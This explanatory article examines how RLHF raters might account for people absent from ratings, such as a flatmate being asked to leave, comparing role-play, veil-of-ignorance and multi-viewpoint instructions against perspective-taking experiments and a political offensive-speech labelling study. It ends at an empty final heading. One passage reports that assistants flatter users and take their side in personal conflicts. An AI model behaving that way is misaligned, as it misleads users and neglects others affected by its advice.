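# Rating AI responses from other people's positions: role-play, the veil of ignorance and labels from several viewpoints

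## Rating an AI response on behalf of someone who is absent

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn how to respond partly from ratings. Raters read several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to write more responses like it. A rater may be a person or a language model standing in for one. Many requests to assistants concern someone other than the user, such as a complaint about a colleague, a quarrel with a sister or a message to a tenant. An affected party is anyone, other than the user, whose interests a response affects. Affected parties are often not among the raters.

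Researchers have tried several ways to include absent people's interests in the ratings without finding those people. They can ask raters to judge as the affected person would, or as if they did not know which of the people involved they were, which political philosophers call the veil of ignorance. They can also ask one rater to judge the same response several times, each time from a different person's position. All three methods substitute imagined judgments for real ones, so it matters how well raters imagine them and how much more it would cost to ask the people themselves.

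### How a rating reaches the assistant

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then collects preferences and trains a "reward model" to predict them, and finally trains the language model further to get higher scores from the reward model.

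OpenAI's InstructGPT model is a well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them requests, most of which customers had typed into its test page. For each request, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking shows which response is higher in every pair, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The rankings covered about 33,000 requests.

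The reward model is a language model with its last layer changed, so that it takes in a request and a response and puts out a single number. The standard formula ties the numbers to the raters' choices:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, and equal scores give 50%. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.39 points, since 1 / (1 + e^−1.39) ≈ 0.8. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

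In the last step, the assistant answers new requests and the reward model scores the answers. Training then shifts the assistant toward higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. InstructGPT went through this stage on about 31,000 requests without any human labels. Habits in how raters compare responses can therefore spread to responses that no rater reads.

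Some newer recipes train the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Language models also do part of the rating. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown, though the leading companies still guard their human ratings as a competitive advantage. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers reward correct answers. No program can check whether a message to a flatmate is correct, so such requests still depend on somebody's preference.

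### Where the flatmate drops out

Suppose a user wants a message telling a flatmate to leave. Response A is blunt: "I need you out by Sunday. I'm not going to discuss it." Response B offers a month's notice: "I'd like to live on my own again. Could you find somewhere else within a month?" The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for each person's welfare under the two responses.

| | User | Flatmate | Landlord | Total | Lowest |
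|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (blunt) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| Response B (a month's notice) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 5 |

A real rater has no such table, only two draft messages and the request, which gives the user's side in the user's words. The instructions then determine whose satisfaction counts. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told raters to favour "whatever answer you personally find more useful". For borderline cases in their final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues offered raters the question "which output would you rather receive", with the rater as the person the assistant is trying to help. A rater who follows either wording takes the user's position, from which A wins by 10 to 6. The reward model then receives the request, the winning response and the losing one. If the rater didn't consider the flatmate, no later step in the process will make up for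 it.

OpenAI's contractors had instructions about harm, but while producing the training data they had to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first and defined harm to cover people in general. Even then, one question they gave contractors for close cases was which response was more likely to harm an end user, and they described end users as "the people who will be most impacted by the task". That description is wrong for the flatmate message. The team had earlier asked contractors to mark responses as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's customers do not represent everyone language models affect.

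Collecting ratings from users would not help the flatmate either. Chat services already show some users two responses side by side and record which one they pick. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, cite evidence that users rate flattering models as better and trust them more. They also argue that assistants take the user's side in personal conflicts partly because training centres on the user and leaves out the other people the advice affects.

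### Four instructions for the same pair

A developer who wants the flatmate to count can leave the two responses as they are and change what the rater reads above them.

| Instruction | Wording a rater might see | Response it could favour |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Which response is more helpful? Go by the one you would rather get back from the assistant." | A |
| Role-play | "You are the flatmate this message is about. Answer as the flatmate would: which response should the assistant give?" | B |
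| Veil | "You are the user, the flatmate or the landlord. You do not know which, and each is equally likely. Which response should the assistant give?" | A or B |
| Several viewpoints in turn | "Answer three times. Which response should the assistant give if you are the user? If you are the flatmate? If you are the landlord?" | A, then B, then A |

Under the own-view instruction, a rater may still choose B because they dislike seeing people thrown out at short notice. But the wording gives them no reason to choose it, and a rater working through dozens of items probably won't look for one.

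The result changes from A to B, by 5 to 2, because the developer named the flatmate in the role-play instruction. If the developer had named the landlord, who does slightly better when the matter is over quickly, A would have won again, by 7 to 6. Somebody has to choose whose part the rater plays, and in a case like this that choice determines the result before any rating begins.

A veil instruction avoids that difficulty because it doesn't name anyone, but two raters can follow it and still pick different responses. A rater who averages over the three positions gets 6.3 for A and 5.7 for B and picks A, while a rater who looks only at the worst position picks B. Averaging also assumes that a point of welfare for the user is worth exactly as much as a point for the flatmate, and the instruction includes no guidance on whether to assume that.

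Multi-viewpoint labelling, the last method, keeps the three answers separate and has precedents in social care. *Exploring the views of being a proxy*, an interview study of paid and unpaid carers, recommends that questionnaires filled in for another person record both the carer's own view and the answer the carer thinks the person would give. In AI training, however, someone usually has to combine the labels into one preference. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) describe the common practice of treating raters as interchangeable and settling disagreements by majority vote or averaging. Under a majority vote, the three flatmate labels would give A by two votes to one, so including the flatmate's view would not change the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a rule that lets any party veto a response, which would give B, provided the user and the landlord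 found it acceptable.

### What the rater is supposed to imagine

Under the role-play wording in the table, the rater answers as the flatmate would. Small changes to that wording produce a different task. "How would you feel if you got this message?" is about the rater, placed in the flatmate's position but with the rater's own temperament, savings and friends with spare rooms. "How will the flatmate feel?" is about the flatmate's state of mind. For "What would the flatmate say if we asked?", the rater has to predict the flatmate's answer, which may not match what the flatmate feels.

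Psychologists have long distinguished imagining how another person feels from imagining how you would feel in their place. Batson et al. (1997), in *Perspective-taking*, argued that people often confuse the two, and that the first evokes empathy while the second evokes both empathy and distress. Gouveia, Janvier and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, showed 63 cancer-care professionals and nursing students in Montreal a video in which actors re-enacted interviews with parents of children with cancer. One group had to imagine "how you would feel if you were living the same thing", and the other "how each parent feels about his/her story". The viewers then wrote down what they thought the parents had been thinking and feeling at 18 points, and the researchers compared their answers with the parents' own reports.

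The first group scored 53.2 out of 100 and the second 56.3, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few people. Brief instructions seem to have little effect, and raters may not follow them. Both groups reported concentrating on the parents' feelings to about the same degree. Across the two groups, though, people who concentrated more on their own feelings tended to match the parents less well, as one would expect if they were projecting, or assuming that others feel as they do.

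The third task is common in health research. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, a review of studies on dementia, quotes one questionnaire that asks relatives to give the answer they think the patient would give, and another that asks them to rate the patient's situation as they see it themselves. A vicarious label is a rater's prediction of the label another person would give, and a first-person label is the one that person actually gives.

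For an ordinary flatmate, the three tasks will often lead to the same response. They lead to different ones in a case like the following, which is also invented. A man with dementia lives in a care home, and his daughter asks an assistant to write to the home agreeing to move him from a single room into a shared one. She mentions that he is frightened when he wakes alone at night, that he calms down when somebody else is there, and that he tells everyone he is going home on Sunday. A rater scores the letter from 1 to 7 on his behalf.

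- Imagining themselves in his place, the rater hates the loss of privacy and gives it a 2.
- Imagining how he feels, the rater thinks of the nights and gives it a 6.
- Predicting what he would say, the rater expects him to answer that he doesn't mind, since he is leaving on Sunday anyway, and gives it a 4.

The 2 comes from the rater's own love of privacy and has little to do with the flatmate. Choosing between the other two scores is harder. The 4 is based on his word, which rests on a false belief. The 6 is based on his welfare, and a rater who reasons that way would have to give a 6 even if he objected loudly to the move. A flatmate is an adult who can speak for themselves, so predicting their answer seems the better default. It leaves them as the judge of their own interests, and a researcher can check the prediction by asking them.

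Evidence suggests that the wording of the question matters in dementia care. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* cites a meta-analysis of the gap between patients' ratings of their own quality of life and their carers' ratings of it. When carers gave their own view, the gap was 0.532 on a standardised scale, roughly half the usual spread between people. When they tried to answer as the patient would, it was 0.250. The comparison favours the second wording, because it takes the patients' own answers as the standard and the second wording asks carers to predict those answers.

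### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is how far raters agree with one another, and a developer can compute it from the ratings alone as long as two people rate the same item. Accuracy is how far an imagined judgment matches the affected person's own judgment. Measuring it requires a label from that person, which is what the imagined judgment was meant to replace.

Raw percentages of agreement flatter the raters, because two people who tossed coins would also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

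κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare responses to 100 requests and agree on 70 of them, and chance alone would produce 50 agreements. Then kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The chance figure depends on how often each rater picks each kind of response. If each picks the blunter response in 80% of cases, they will agree by chance in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, and the same 70 agreements give a kappa of only 0.06.

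Agreement between raters in RLHF is moderate. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues, and Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a figure of 63% for Anthropic's early raters. If raters would agree on half of all comparisons by chance, the kappas are about 0.46 and 0.26. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so agreement on those could not be computed. OpenAI also screened candidates partly on how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels. That screening compares one outsider's judgement with another's, so a contractor could pass without ever having judged correctly what a user, let alone a flatmate, would want.

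Some of the disagreement may come from raters who had no opinion before they were asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer rating questions without holding any view, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Raters who must invent a stranger's preference have even less to base their answers on than raters consulting their own.

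High agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, since raters can all rely on the same misleading clue. Suppose the flatmate is furious but replies to response B with a polite "Thanks for letting me know." Ten raters might all label the flatmate "grateful", agreeing perfectly on the wrong answer. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found something similar when it compared the emotions that participants in staged customer-service conversations reported with those that outside annotators saw in the text. Gratitude and desire often appeared only in the annotators' labels. The study suggests that words such as "thank you" and "want" may have prompted these labels.

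Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured the gap on a larger scale. They had 123 American social media users label 729 of their own posts with any of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Six other people labelled each post, as did five language models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers compared the majority label in each group with the poster's own. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

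The language models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, and their labels were also closer to the authors' own. The models averaged 0.40 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when annotators miss an emotion or add one that the author did not mark. People who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of the three scored 0.28. Being similar to the author helped only a little, and even the models missed or misread much of what the authors said they had expressed.

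## Experiments on imagining another person's position

A role-play instruction rests on the assumption that people judge someone else's mind better when told to imagine being that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) gave 336 online workers a description of tests that measure how well people read others. They asked whether participants told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better than participants given no instruction. About 68% shared the assumption that the instruction would help, 16% expected it to make participants do worse, and the rest expected no difference.

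The three psychologists had also expected an improvement. They ran 25 experiments because they kept looking for a situation in which the instruction would help.

### Faces, smiles and lies

The first 15 experiments involved strangers. Depending on the experiment, participants named the emotion in 24 photographs of faces or body postures, chose one of four words to describe a pair of eyes, sorted 20 filmed smiles into genuine and fake, or judged whether people on video were lying. One group just took the test, while another first read a standard instruction from earlier research. The instruction told them to adopt the person's perspective, "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person", and reminded them that the person might see things differently.

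People given the instruction reported trying harder to adopt the other person's perspective and took longer to answer, but they scored slightly lower. In the first experiment they got an average of 17.9 of the 24 faces right, against 19.1 for the group without the instruction. Across all 15 experiments the effect was −0.26, or about a quarter of the usual spread between people's scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to −0.12.

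The results varied a good deal between experiments. In one experiment on fake smiles, the instruction lowered the average score from 13.7 to 12.2 out of 20, and in the next it raised the average from 12.4 to 14.1. On lies, both groups scored just under 5 out of 10, about what guessing would give. Eyal and colleagues also told people to think hard, to trust their intuition or to copy the expression they saw, and none of these instructions raised accuracy.

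These tests are quite different from rating a message to a flatmate, because a photograph gives participants little information about the person and the correct answer comes from the test's key rather than from the person pictured. In the next nine experiments, participants worked in pairs and predicted each other's answers. Romantic partners predicted how much the other liked 37 activities, from bowling to washing up, or whether the other agreed with a list of opinions. Strangers who had just chatted for a few minutes predicted each other's taste in films, jokes, videos or art.

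Again the instruction didn't help. Predictions were slightly further off on average (an effect of 0.16, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.30), and two other measures of accuracy showed no reliable change. In two of the experiments, another group had to concentrate on what the partner thought, or on the partner's past actions, instead of imagining being the partner. Using that group in the comparison didn't meaningfully change the results. A developer who swaps "you are the flatmate" for "think about what the flatmate thinks" shouldn't expect much from the change.

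Pooling all 25 experiments gives an effect of −0.23, with an interval from −0.32 to −0.13. An average person who had imagined being the other person would score below about 59% of those who had not. The loss is small, and the instruction may do no harm in some settings, but the lack of benefit matters more for anyone planning to use it on raters.

People's confidence did not match their accuracy well either. Those who followed the instruction expected to get fewer answers right when judging strangers' faces and voices. When they judged partners or new acquaintances, their confidence did not drop, and in some experiments it rose without any gain in accuracy.

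### Asking the partner

The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements. One of these groups asked about all 20, and two asked about half.

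| | Own strategy | Imagined being the partner | Asked about half (two groups) | Asked about all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss, in scale points | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Exactly right, out of 20 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Number they thought they had exactly right | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.5 and 13.5 | 14.8 |

People who have heard the answers unsurprisingly predict them better, although the partners had only talked and the predictors still had to turn the talk into numbers. The groups that asked about only half of the statements are more informative. Their predictions improved for the statements they had discussed but were no better than the first group's for the rest. Eyal and colleagues had chosen largely unrelated statements, so an answer to one revealed little about the others. Where opinions are related, one answer should help predict others. A developer who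 asks some flatmates about notice periods may learn something about other messages on moving out, but probably not about messages on unpaid bills.

Some of the gain may have come from persuasion, because couples who discussed every statement gave somewhat more similar opinions afterwards than couples who had not. The groups were small, at about 20 couples each, but the difference between asking about everything and using one's own strategy was large on all three of the paper's accuracy measures.

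The last row of the table shows that people who had asked about everything got 4.6 more statements exactly right than people who had imagined the other person's position, but they thought they were ahead by only 1.3. Anyone who relies on raters to notice when they are guessing should worry about this gap. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, concluded that people undervalue asking because they can't tell, while trying to understand someone, whether their method is working.

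Epley (2014), in *Be Mindwise*, gives an example from outside the laboratory. When the US government was considering letting gay and lesbian soldiers serve openly, 1,167 retired officers warned in an open letter that the change would damage morale and eventually break the volunteer force. The Pentagon surveyed 115,052 soldiers, and 70% expected no effect or a positive one. A year after the change, a study found that it had been a "non-event". The officers were also campaigning against the change, so their letter is an imperfect test of how well they imagined the soldiers' reactions. But they had once been in the soldiers' position, and many raters who role-play will have less experience of the position they are asked to imagine.

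### Less projection without more accuracy

The instruction does change how people think. In four of the experiments, participants also read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in the red container first. People tend to overestimate this because they know where the violin is and project that knowledge onto her. In one experiment, the average estimate was 39% without the instruction and 28% with it.

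Projecting less leads to better answers in this task because the story makes clear what participants know that Vicki doesn't. But a rater seldom knows whether another person's opinions and feelings differ from their own, or in which direction.

Suppose a rater has to predict how two flatmates, Ana and Ben, would each score the message offering a month's notice, from 1 to 7. The rater would give it a 6 and assumes that people asked to move out typically give such messages a 3. Without an instruction, the rater relies mostly on their own view and predicts 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 for each flatmate. When told to imagine being the flatmate, the rater halves the weight on their own view and predicts 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2. Ana, who wants to move anyway, actually gives the message a 6, and Ben gives it a 2.

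| | Prediction for both | Miss for Ana | Miss for Ben | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Told to imagine | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The rater now projects less, and the error in the prediction for Ana triples. The error for Ben shrinks by as much as Ana's grows, so the average error stays the same. If most flatmates were like Ana, the instruction would make the ratings worse. Either way, the rater gives Ana and Ben the same number, because the instruction contains no information about how they differ.

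Eyal and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1987 study in which married people predicted each other's preferences. They would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them about everything. Spouses tend to be alike, so any guess that differed from their own view was more likely to be wrong.

The example also suggests why perspective-taking has a better reputation than these results support. Researchers have often studied people whose views they already knew to be far apart, such as buyers and sellers, negotiators, or supporters of rival political parties, which is like testing the instruction only on Ben. Any shift away from the rater's own view will then look like insight. A developer who knows how raters and flatmates differ could use a role-play instruction to correct for the difference, but could also just tell the raters about it.

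All the participants in these experiments were asked to predict another person's answers, so even those not told to take that person's perspective were already thinking about them. An AI rater with the own-view instruction may not be thinking about the flatmate at all. Eyal and colleagues allow that perspective-taking could help people use knowledge they already have but would otherwise overlook, as when a politician considers what citizens think before proposing a policy. A role-play instruction might well improve on the own-view instruction, then, by making the rater consider the flatmate. The experiments give no reason to think it would do better than a plain question such as "which response would the flatmate prefer?"

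### Later tests and contrary results

In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) studied a task closer to the rater's. Across four studies, 803 people watched videos of young women describing something bad that had really happened to them, such as a parent's illness or signs that a partner was cheating. The viewers rated how strongly each woman had felt ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with her own. In the third study, the researchers asked some of the 207 viewers to imagine themselves in the woman's situation, asked others to imagine her feelings, and gave the rest no instruction. The three groups were about equally accurate.

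In the second study, half the viewers rated how they themselves would have felt before rating the woman's feelings. Their ratings of her feelings differed from her own answers by a total of 19.8 points over the ten scales, compared with 18.5 for viewers who rated her first. The difference is small, but a developer collecting labels from several viewpoints can avoid it without extra work by asking raters for the flatmate's label before their own.

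Viewers who were more familiar with the kind of experience described were less accurate, though 77% of people asked in the third study had predicted the opposite. In the fourth study, this was partly explained by the distress that the stories caused in people with similar memories. The finding is a correlation, and the question about familiarity also covered things that had happened to an acquaintance, so it doesn't justify avoiding raters who have been evicted. But these raters may be recalling their own eviction when they score somebody else's message.

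Some studies do link perspective-taking to more accurate judgments of other people. *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?* (2019) reports that people who say they often take others' perspectives do better on a range of emotion-recognition tests. They may simply be more perceptive, in which case a developer could select people with the trait but not produce it with an instruction. In the first of three preregistered experiments by Erle and Funk, taking another person's visual viewpoint made people slightly more accurate at recognising emotions. Eyal and colleagues discuss a 2013 experiment in which perspective-taking helped people tell generous partners from selfish ones in a money game. However, the partners were hypothetical, and the researchers had decided which ones counted as generous.

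The evidence for feedback is firmer. In *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021), participants knew that a speaker was being sarcastic and had to judge how a less informed person would take the message. After one round of feedback on how such people had actually taken it, participants were less likely to assume that the sarcasm was obvious. Here too, the two sides were known to have different knowledge. The equivalent for AI raters would be to show them some labels from actual flatmates before they begin.

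Perspective-taking may have benefits other than accuracy. In experiments by Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues, people who felt empathy for one member of a stigmatised group came to view the whole group more favourably. That result doesn't hold everywhere. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases against American Indians* (2020) bases the conclusion in its title on evidence from a museum and a laboratory. *Do You See What I See?* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes a meta-analysis, stresses that the effect on hostility between groups depends on people's motives and on how the groups got on beforehand.

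The evidence on selfishness is mixed as well. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* summarises research in which people had to give either themselves or somebody else the more attractive of two tasks. Imagining the other person's feelings made them more likely to favour that person, but imagining themselves in the other's place did not. Epley describes a negotiation exercise in which four people represented fishing groups that shared a declining stock of cod. Those who first considered what each of the others would think fair took more fish, because they expected the others to be greedy. A rater who plays the landlord may likewise assume that the landlord is greedy, and label the responses according to what a greedy landlord would prefer.

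### Taking one person's side

A rater who imagines the flatmate's position perfectly still has to consider the user and the landlord. Batson, Klein and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, tested how empathy for one person affects the way people treat others. Participants heard a recorded interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. Some were told to stay objective, and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who had been waiting longer or needed it more. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her, compared with about three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

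In the other experiment, participants divided a pleasant and an unpleasant task between two strangers. Those led to feel empathy for one stranger were more likely to give that person the pleasant task instead of deciding fairly. Afterwards they agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral. A rater playing the flatmate could likewise choose the response that is better for the flatmate while believing another is fairer, and the recorded preference would not show this. Asking the rater afterwards which response was fairest to everyone might reveal the conflict.

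In the Sheri experiment, the instruction to be objective may itself have suppressed ordinary sympathy. Israelashvili and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who imagine another's feelings react much like people given no instruction. If so, part of the gap between the groups came from the objective group holding back, and a role-play instruction would add less partiality than that gap implies. Even without any instruction, raters might then favour whoever has the most moving story in the request, often the user.

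People's sympathy for someone also depends on things unrelated to what is at stake. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, describes an experiment in which female students read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Readers felt least concern for the student, who was most like them. A developer who runs one role-play instruction for a child and another for a landlord will probably get more sympathy for the child, even when the landlord has more to lose.

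Empathy can also turn people against a third party. *When empathy leads to aggression* (Camara, 2025) found that people with more empathy for victims wanted harsher treatment for the aggressors, mainly because they judged the aggressors more negatively. When a user wants help with a complaint about bullying at work, a rater told to answer as the bullied colleague may prefer the response that is harshest toward the accused colleague, even though the accused is also affected.

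American courts have long dealt with a version of this problem in the golden-rule argument, in which a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place, for instance by asking how much money they would want for a life with that pain. Jurors who do this are in effect setting their own compensation, and courts generally forbid the argument. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Chicago gave the usual reason, that it draws jurors away from neutrality and towards deciding by personal interest and bias instead of by the evidence.

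Critics of the ban object that jurors will imagine the plaintiff's pain anyway, because nobody can put a price on pain without doing so, and that a lawyer can have much the same effect by describing the plaintiff's day in detail. The law is also inconsistent, since jurors deciding whether a defendant was careless have to ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's situation. In 1983 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the ban applied to arguments about damages but not liability, so lawyers could ask jurors to imagine someone's position to understand what that person did, but not to decide how much to award.

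A role-play instruction crosses that line when the rater's choice is final, because the rater is then the only juror and has been told to be the plaintiff. In a trial, the other side's lawyer can object, but when the rater plays the flatmate, nobody can object for the user or the landlord. Multi-viewpoint labelling would give every party a representative, but another rater or a rule would still have to decide between them.

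## Labelling a post as other political groups would see it

A rater who speaks for a party may not know what that party thinks. Online political arguments are well suited to checking this, because researchers can ask a rater to predict whether Republicans will find a comment offensive and then ask Republicans. Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, did this with Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States. Researchers have since changed the method, but the 2023 data are still useful because each group gave its own labels and predicted the other two groups' labels.

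### Nine viewpoints on each comment

The team collected labels for 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 came from general political discussion, 600 contained the word "gun" and 600 contained the word "abortion". To get a mix of mild and harsh general comments, the team ran nine offensive-language detectors and took equal shares of comments that nearly all, about half and almost none of the detectors flagged.

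About 20 people rated each comment. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 66% of the raters were Democrats and only 11% were Independents. The researchers therefore reserved at least six places per comment for each group. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents.

Each rater marked how offensive they found a comment (a first-person label) and how offensive they thought members of each of the other two groups would find it (two vicarious labels). The three groups together gave nine viewpoints, three first-person and six vicarious. To compare the viewpoints, the researchers reduced each answer to "offensive" or "not offensive" and took the majority for each viewpoint.

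One comment called for Donald Trump and everyone associated with the "insurrection" to go to prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to as well, but Independents did not. This looks like projection, though one comment isn't enough to tell how common it was.

### Predictions compared with raters' own opinions

Asking Democrats to predict what offends Republicans is worthwhile only if their predictions match Republicans' views better than their own opinions do. The paper gives the scores for predictions and opinions separately, and the table below pairs them for the 1,110 general comments. The middle columns show Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level. The last column, calculated from the paper's percentages, shows how often a group was wrong when it predicted that a comment would not offend.

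| Raters | Group they predicted | Match of raters' own labels | Match of raters' predictions | Wrong when predicting "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 44% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 47% |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 53% |
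| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 48% |

Raters' predictions matched the target group better than their own opinions did in three pairings, worse in two and equally well in one. The average kappa is 0.39 for both. A rough calculation puts the margin of error on each kappa at about plus or minus 0.08, so none of the differences means much. By raw percentage, the predictions did slightly better, matching the target group on 83.3% of comments on average, against 82.1% for the raters' own labels, a gain of about 14 comments in 1,110.

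The experiments by Eyal and colleagues did not settle whether simply asking raters to predict someone's answer works better than using the raters' own views. In this study, asking for predictions added almost nothing, but the three groups already agreed about most comments, so there was little room for improvement. Predictions may help more when people's interests are opposed, as with a user and a flatmate who is being asked to leave.

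The percentages are also high in large part because each group found most of the general comments offensive (between 81% and 85%). Someone who labelled every comment offensive without reading it would have matched the Republicans on 80.7% of comments, slightly more than the 80.0% that Democrats matched when they tried to predict the Republicans' labels. Kappa corrects for this and would give that person a score of zero.

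The last column is the most worrying for AI training, because a rater who wrongly thinks the affected group won't object to a response will approve it. Democrats predicted that 79.7% of the comments would offend Republicans, close to the actual 80.7%, but they were often wrong about which ones. Of the about 226 comments they predicted would not offend Republicans, about 117 did.

Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were both the worst predictors and the hardest group to predict. However, Republicans may have seemed worse at predicting only because their own labels were less like the Democrats' than the Independents' were. When Republicans predicted Democrats' labels, their agreement with Democrats rose by 0.04, the largest gain in the table. Such rankings also depend on the measure. Democrats were slightly better than Independents at predicting Republicans by kappa (0.37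 against 0.35) but worse by raw percentage (80% against 82%).

All of these figures come from comparing majority labels, usually from six or seven people, which even out individual mistakes. A developer who relies on one rater per item, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, will probably get worse predictions.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

When Democrats and Independents predicted what would offend Republicans, their predictions matched each other at 0.49 but matched the Republicans' own labels at only 0.37 and 0.35. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a moderation team of Democrats and Independents would judge fairly consistently what offends Republicans without reflecting what Republicans actually find offensive. Measuring only the team's reliability would not reveal this problem.

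The abortion comments are a more extreme case. When Republicans and Independents predicted what would offend Democrats, their agreement with each other was 0.57, the highest in the paper's table. Their agreement with the Democrats' own labels was −0.05 and 0.00, no better than chance.

This could happen if both groups rely on the same wrong idea. In an invented example, 50 comments support abortion rights and 50 oppose them, with half of each kind rude and half polite. Republicans and Independents assume that Democrats take offence at anything against abortion rights, so they both label those 50 comments offensive and agree perfectly. But if Democrats actually take offence at the 50 rude comments, whichever side the comments support, the predictions are right only for the 25 rude comments against abortion rights and the 25 polite ones in favour. That is 50 out of 100, the same as expected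 by chance.

The low scores on the abortion comments may instead reflect a problem with the Democrats' labels. The table contains 12 comparisons between groups of people on these comments. Eight involve labels that Democrats produced, either for themselves or as predictions, and all eight lie between −0.05 and 0.06. The four that involve only Republicans and Independents range from 0.15 to 0.57. Democrats may have read these comments very differently from everyone else, but it may also be that many of the Democratic raters were careless or that their data contain an error. If so, the other groups might have understood Democrats better than the scores suggest, because no prediction can match a label that is mostly noise. Checking whether the Democrats agreed among themselves on these comments would help to decide between the explanations.

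The gun comments raise the same doubt about all three groups. All 12 comparisons fall between −0.05 and 0.10, including the one between Democrats' and Independents' own opinions, which was 0.43 on general comments. Americans' division over guns is unlikely to explain by itself why all three groups agree only at chance level. The gun results are therefore weak evidence about how well the groups understand one another, and the general comments better support the claim that raters can agree without being accurate.

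On the abortion comments, Republicans' and Independents' own labels matched at 0.36. The match fell to 0.15 when Independents predicted what would offend Republicans, and to 0.18 when Republicans predicted what would offend Independents. Both groups would have been about twice as close if they had given their own opinion. Like the married people in the 1987 study, they seem to have assumed differences that weren't there.

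### The 2024 follow-up

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), from the same laboratory, reanalysed the data using CrowdTruth, a set of measures that score raters largely by how much they agree with others who labelled the same items, while allowing for ambiguous items. A developer who removes raters with low scores can catch people who click at random. But if most raters share a mistaken idea of what offends Democrats, this filter will favour raters who share it, and a rater with a more accurate idea may get a low score.

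Members of the same group often disagree too. One comment in the follow-up contained an attack on Democrats. All the Independents and 78% of the Republicans labelled it offensive, but only 66% of the Democrats did, and Democratic women were split evenly. These percentages come from only a handful of raters in each group. Still, a rater asked whether Democrats would find that comment offensive has to give one answer for people who disagree, and "yes" would be wrong for about a third of them.

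### Predicting a percentage

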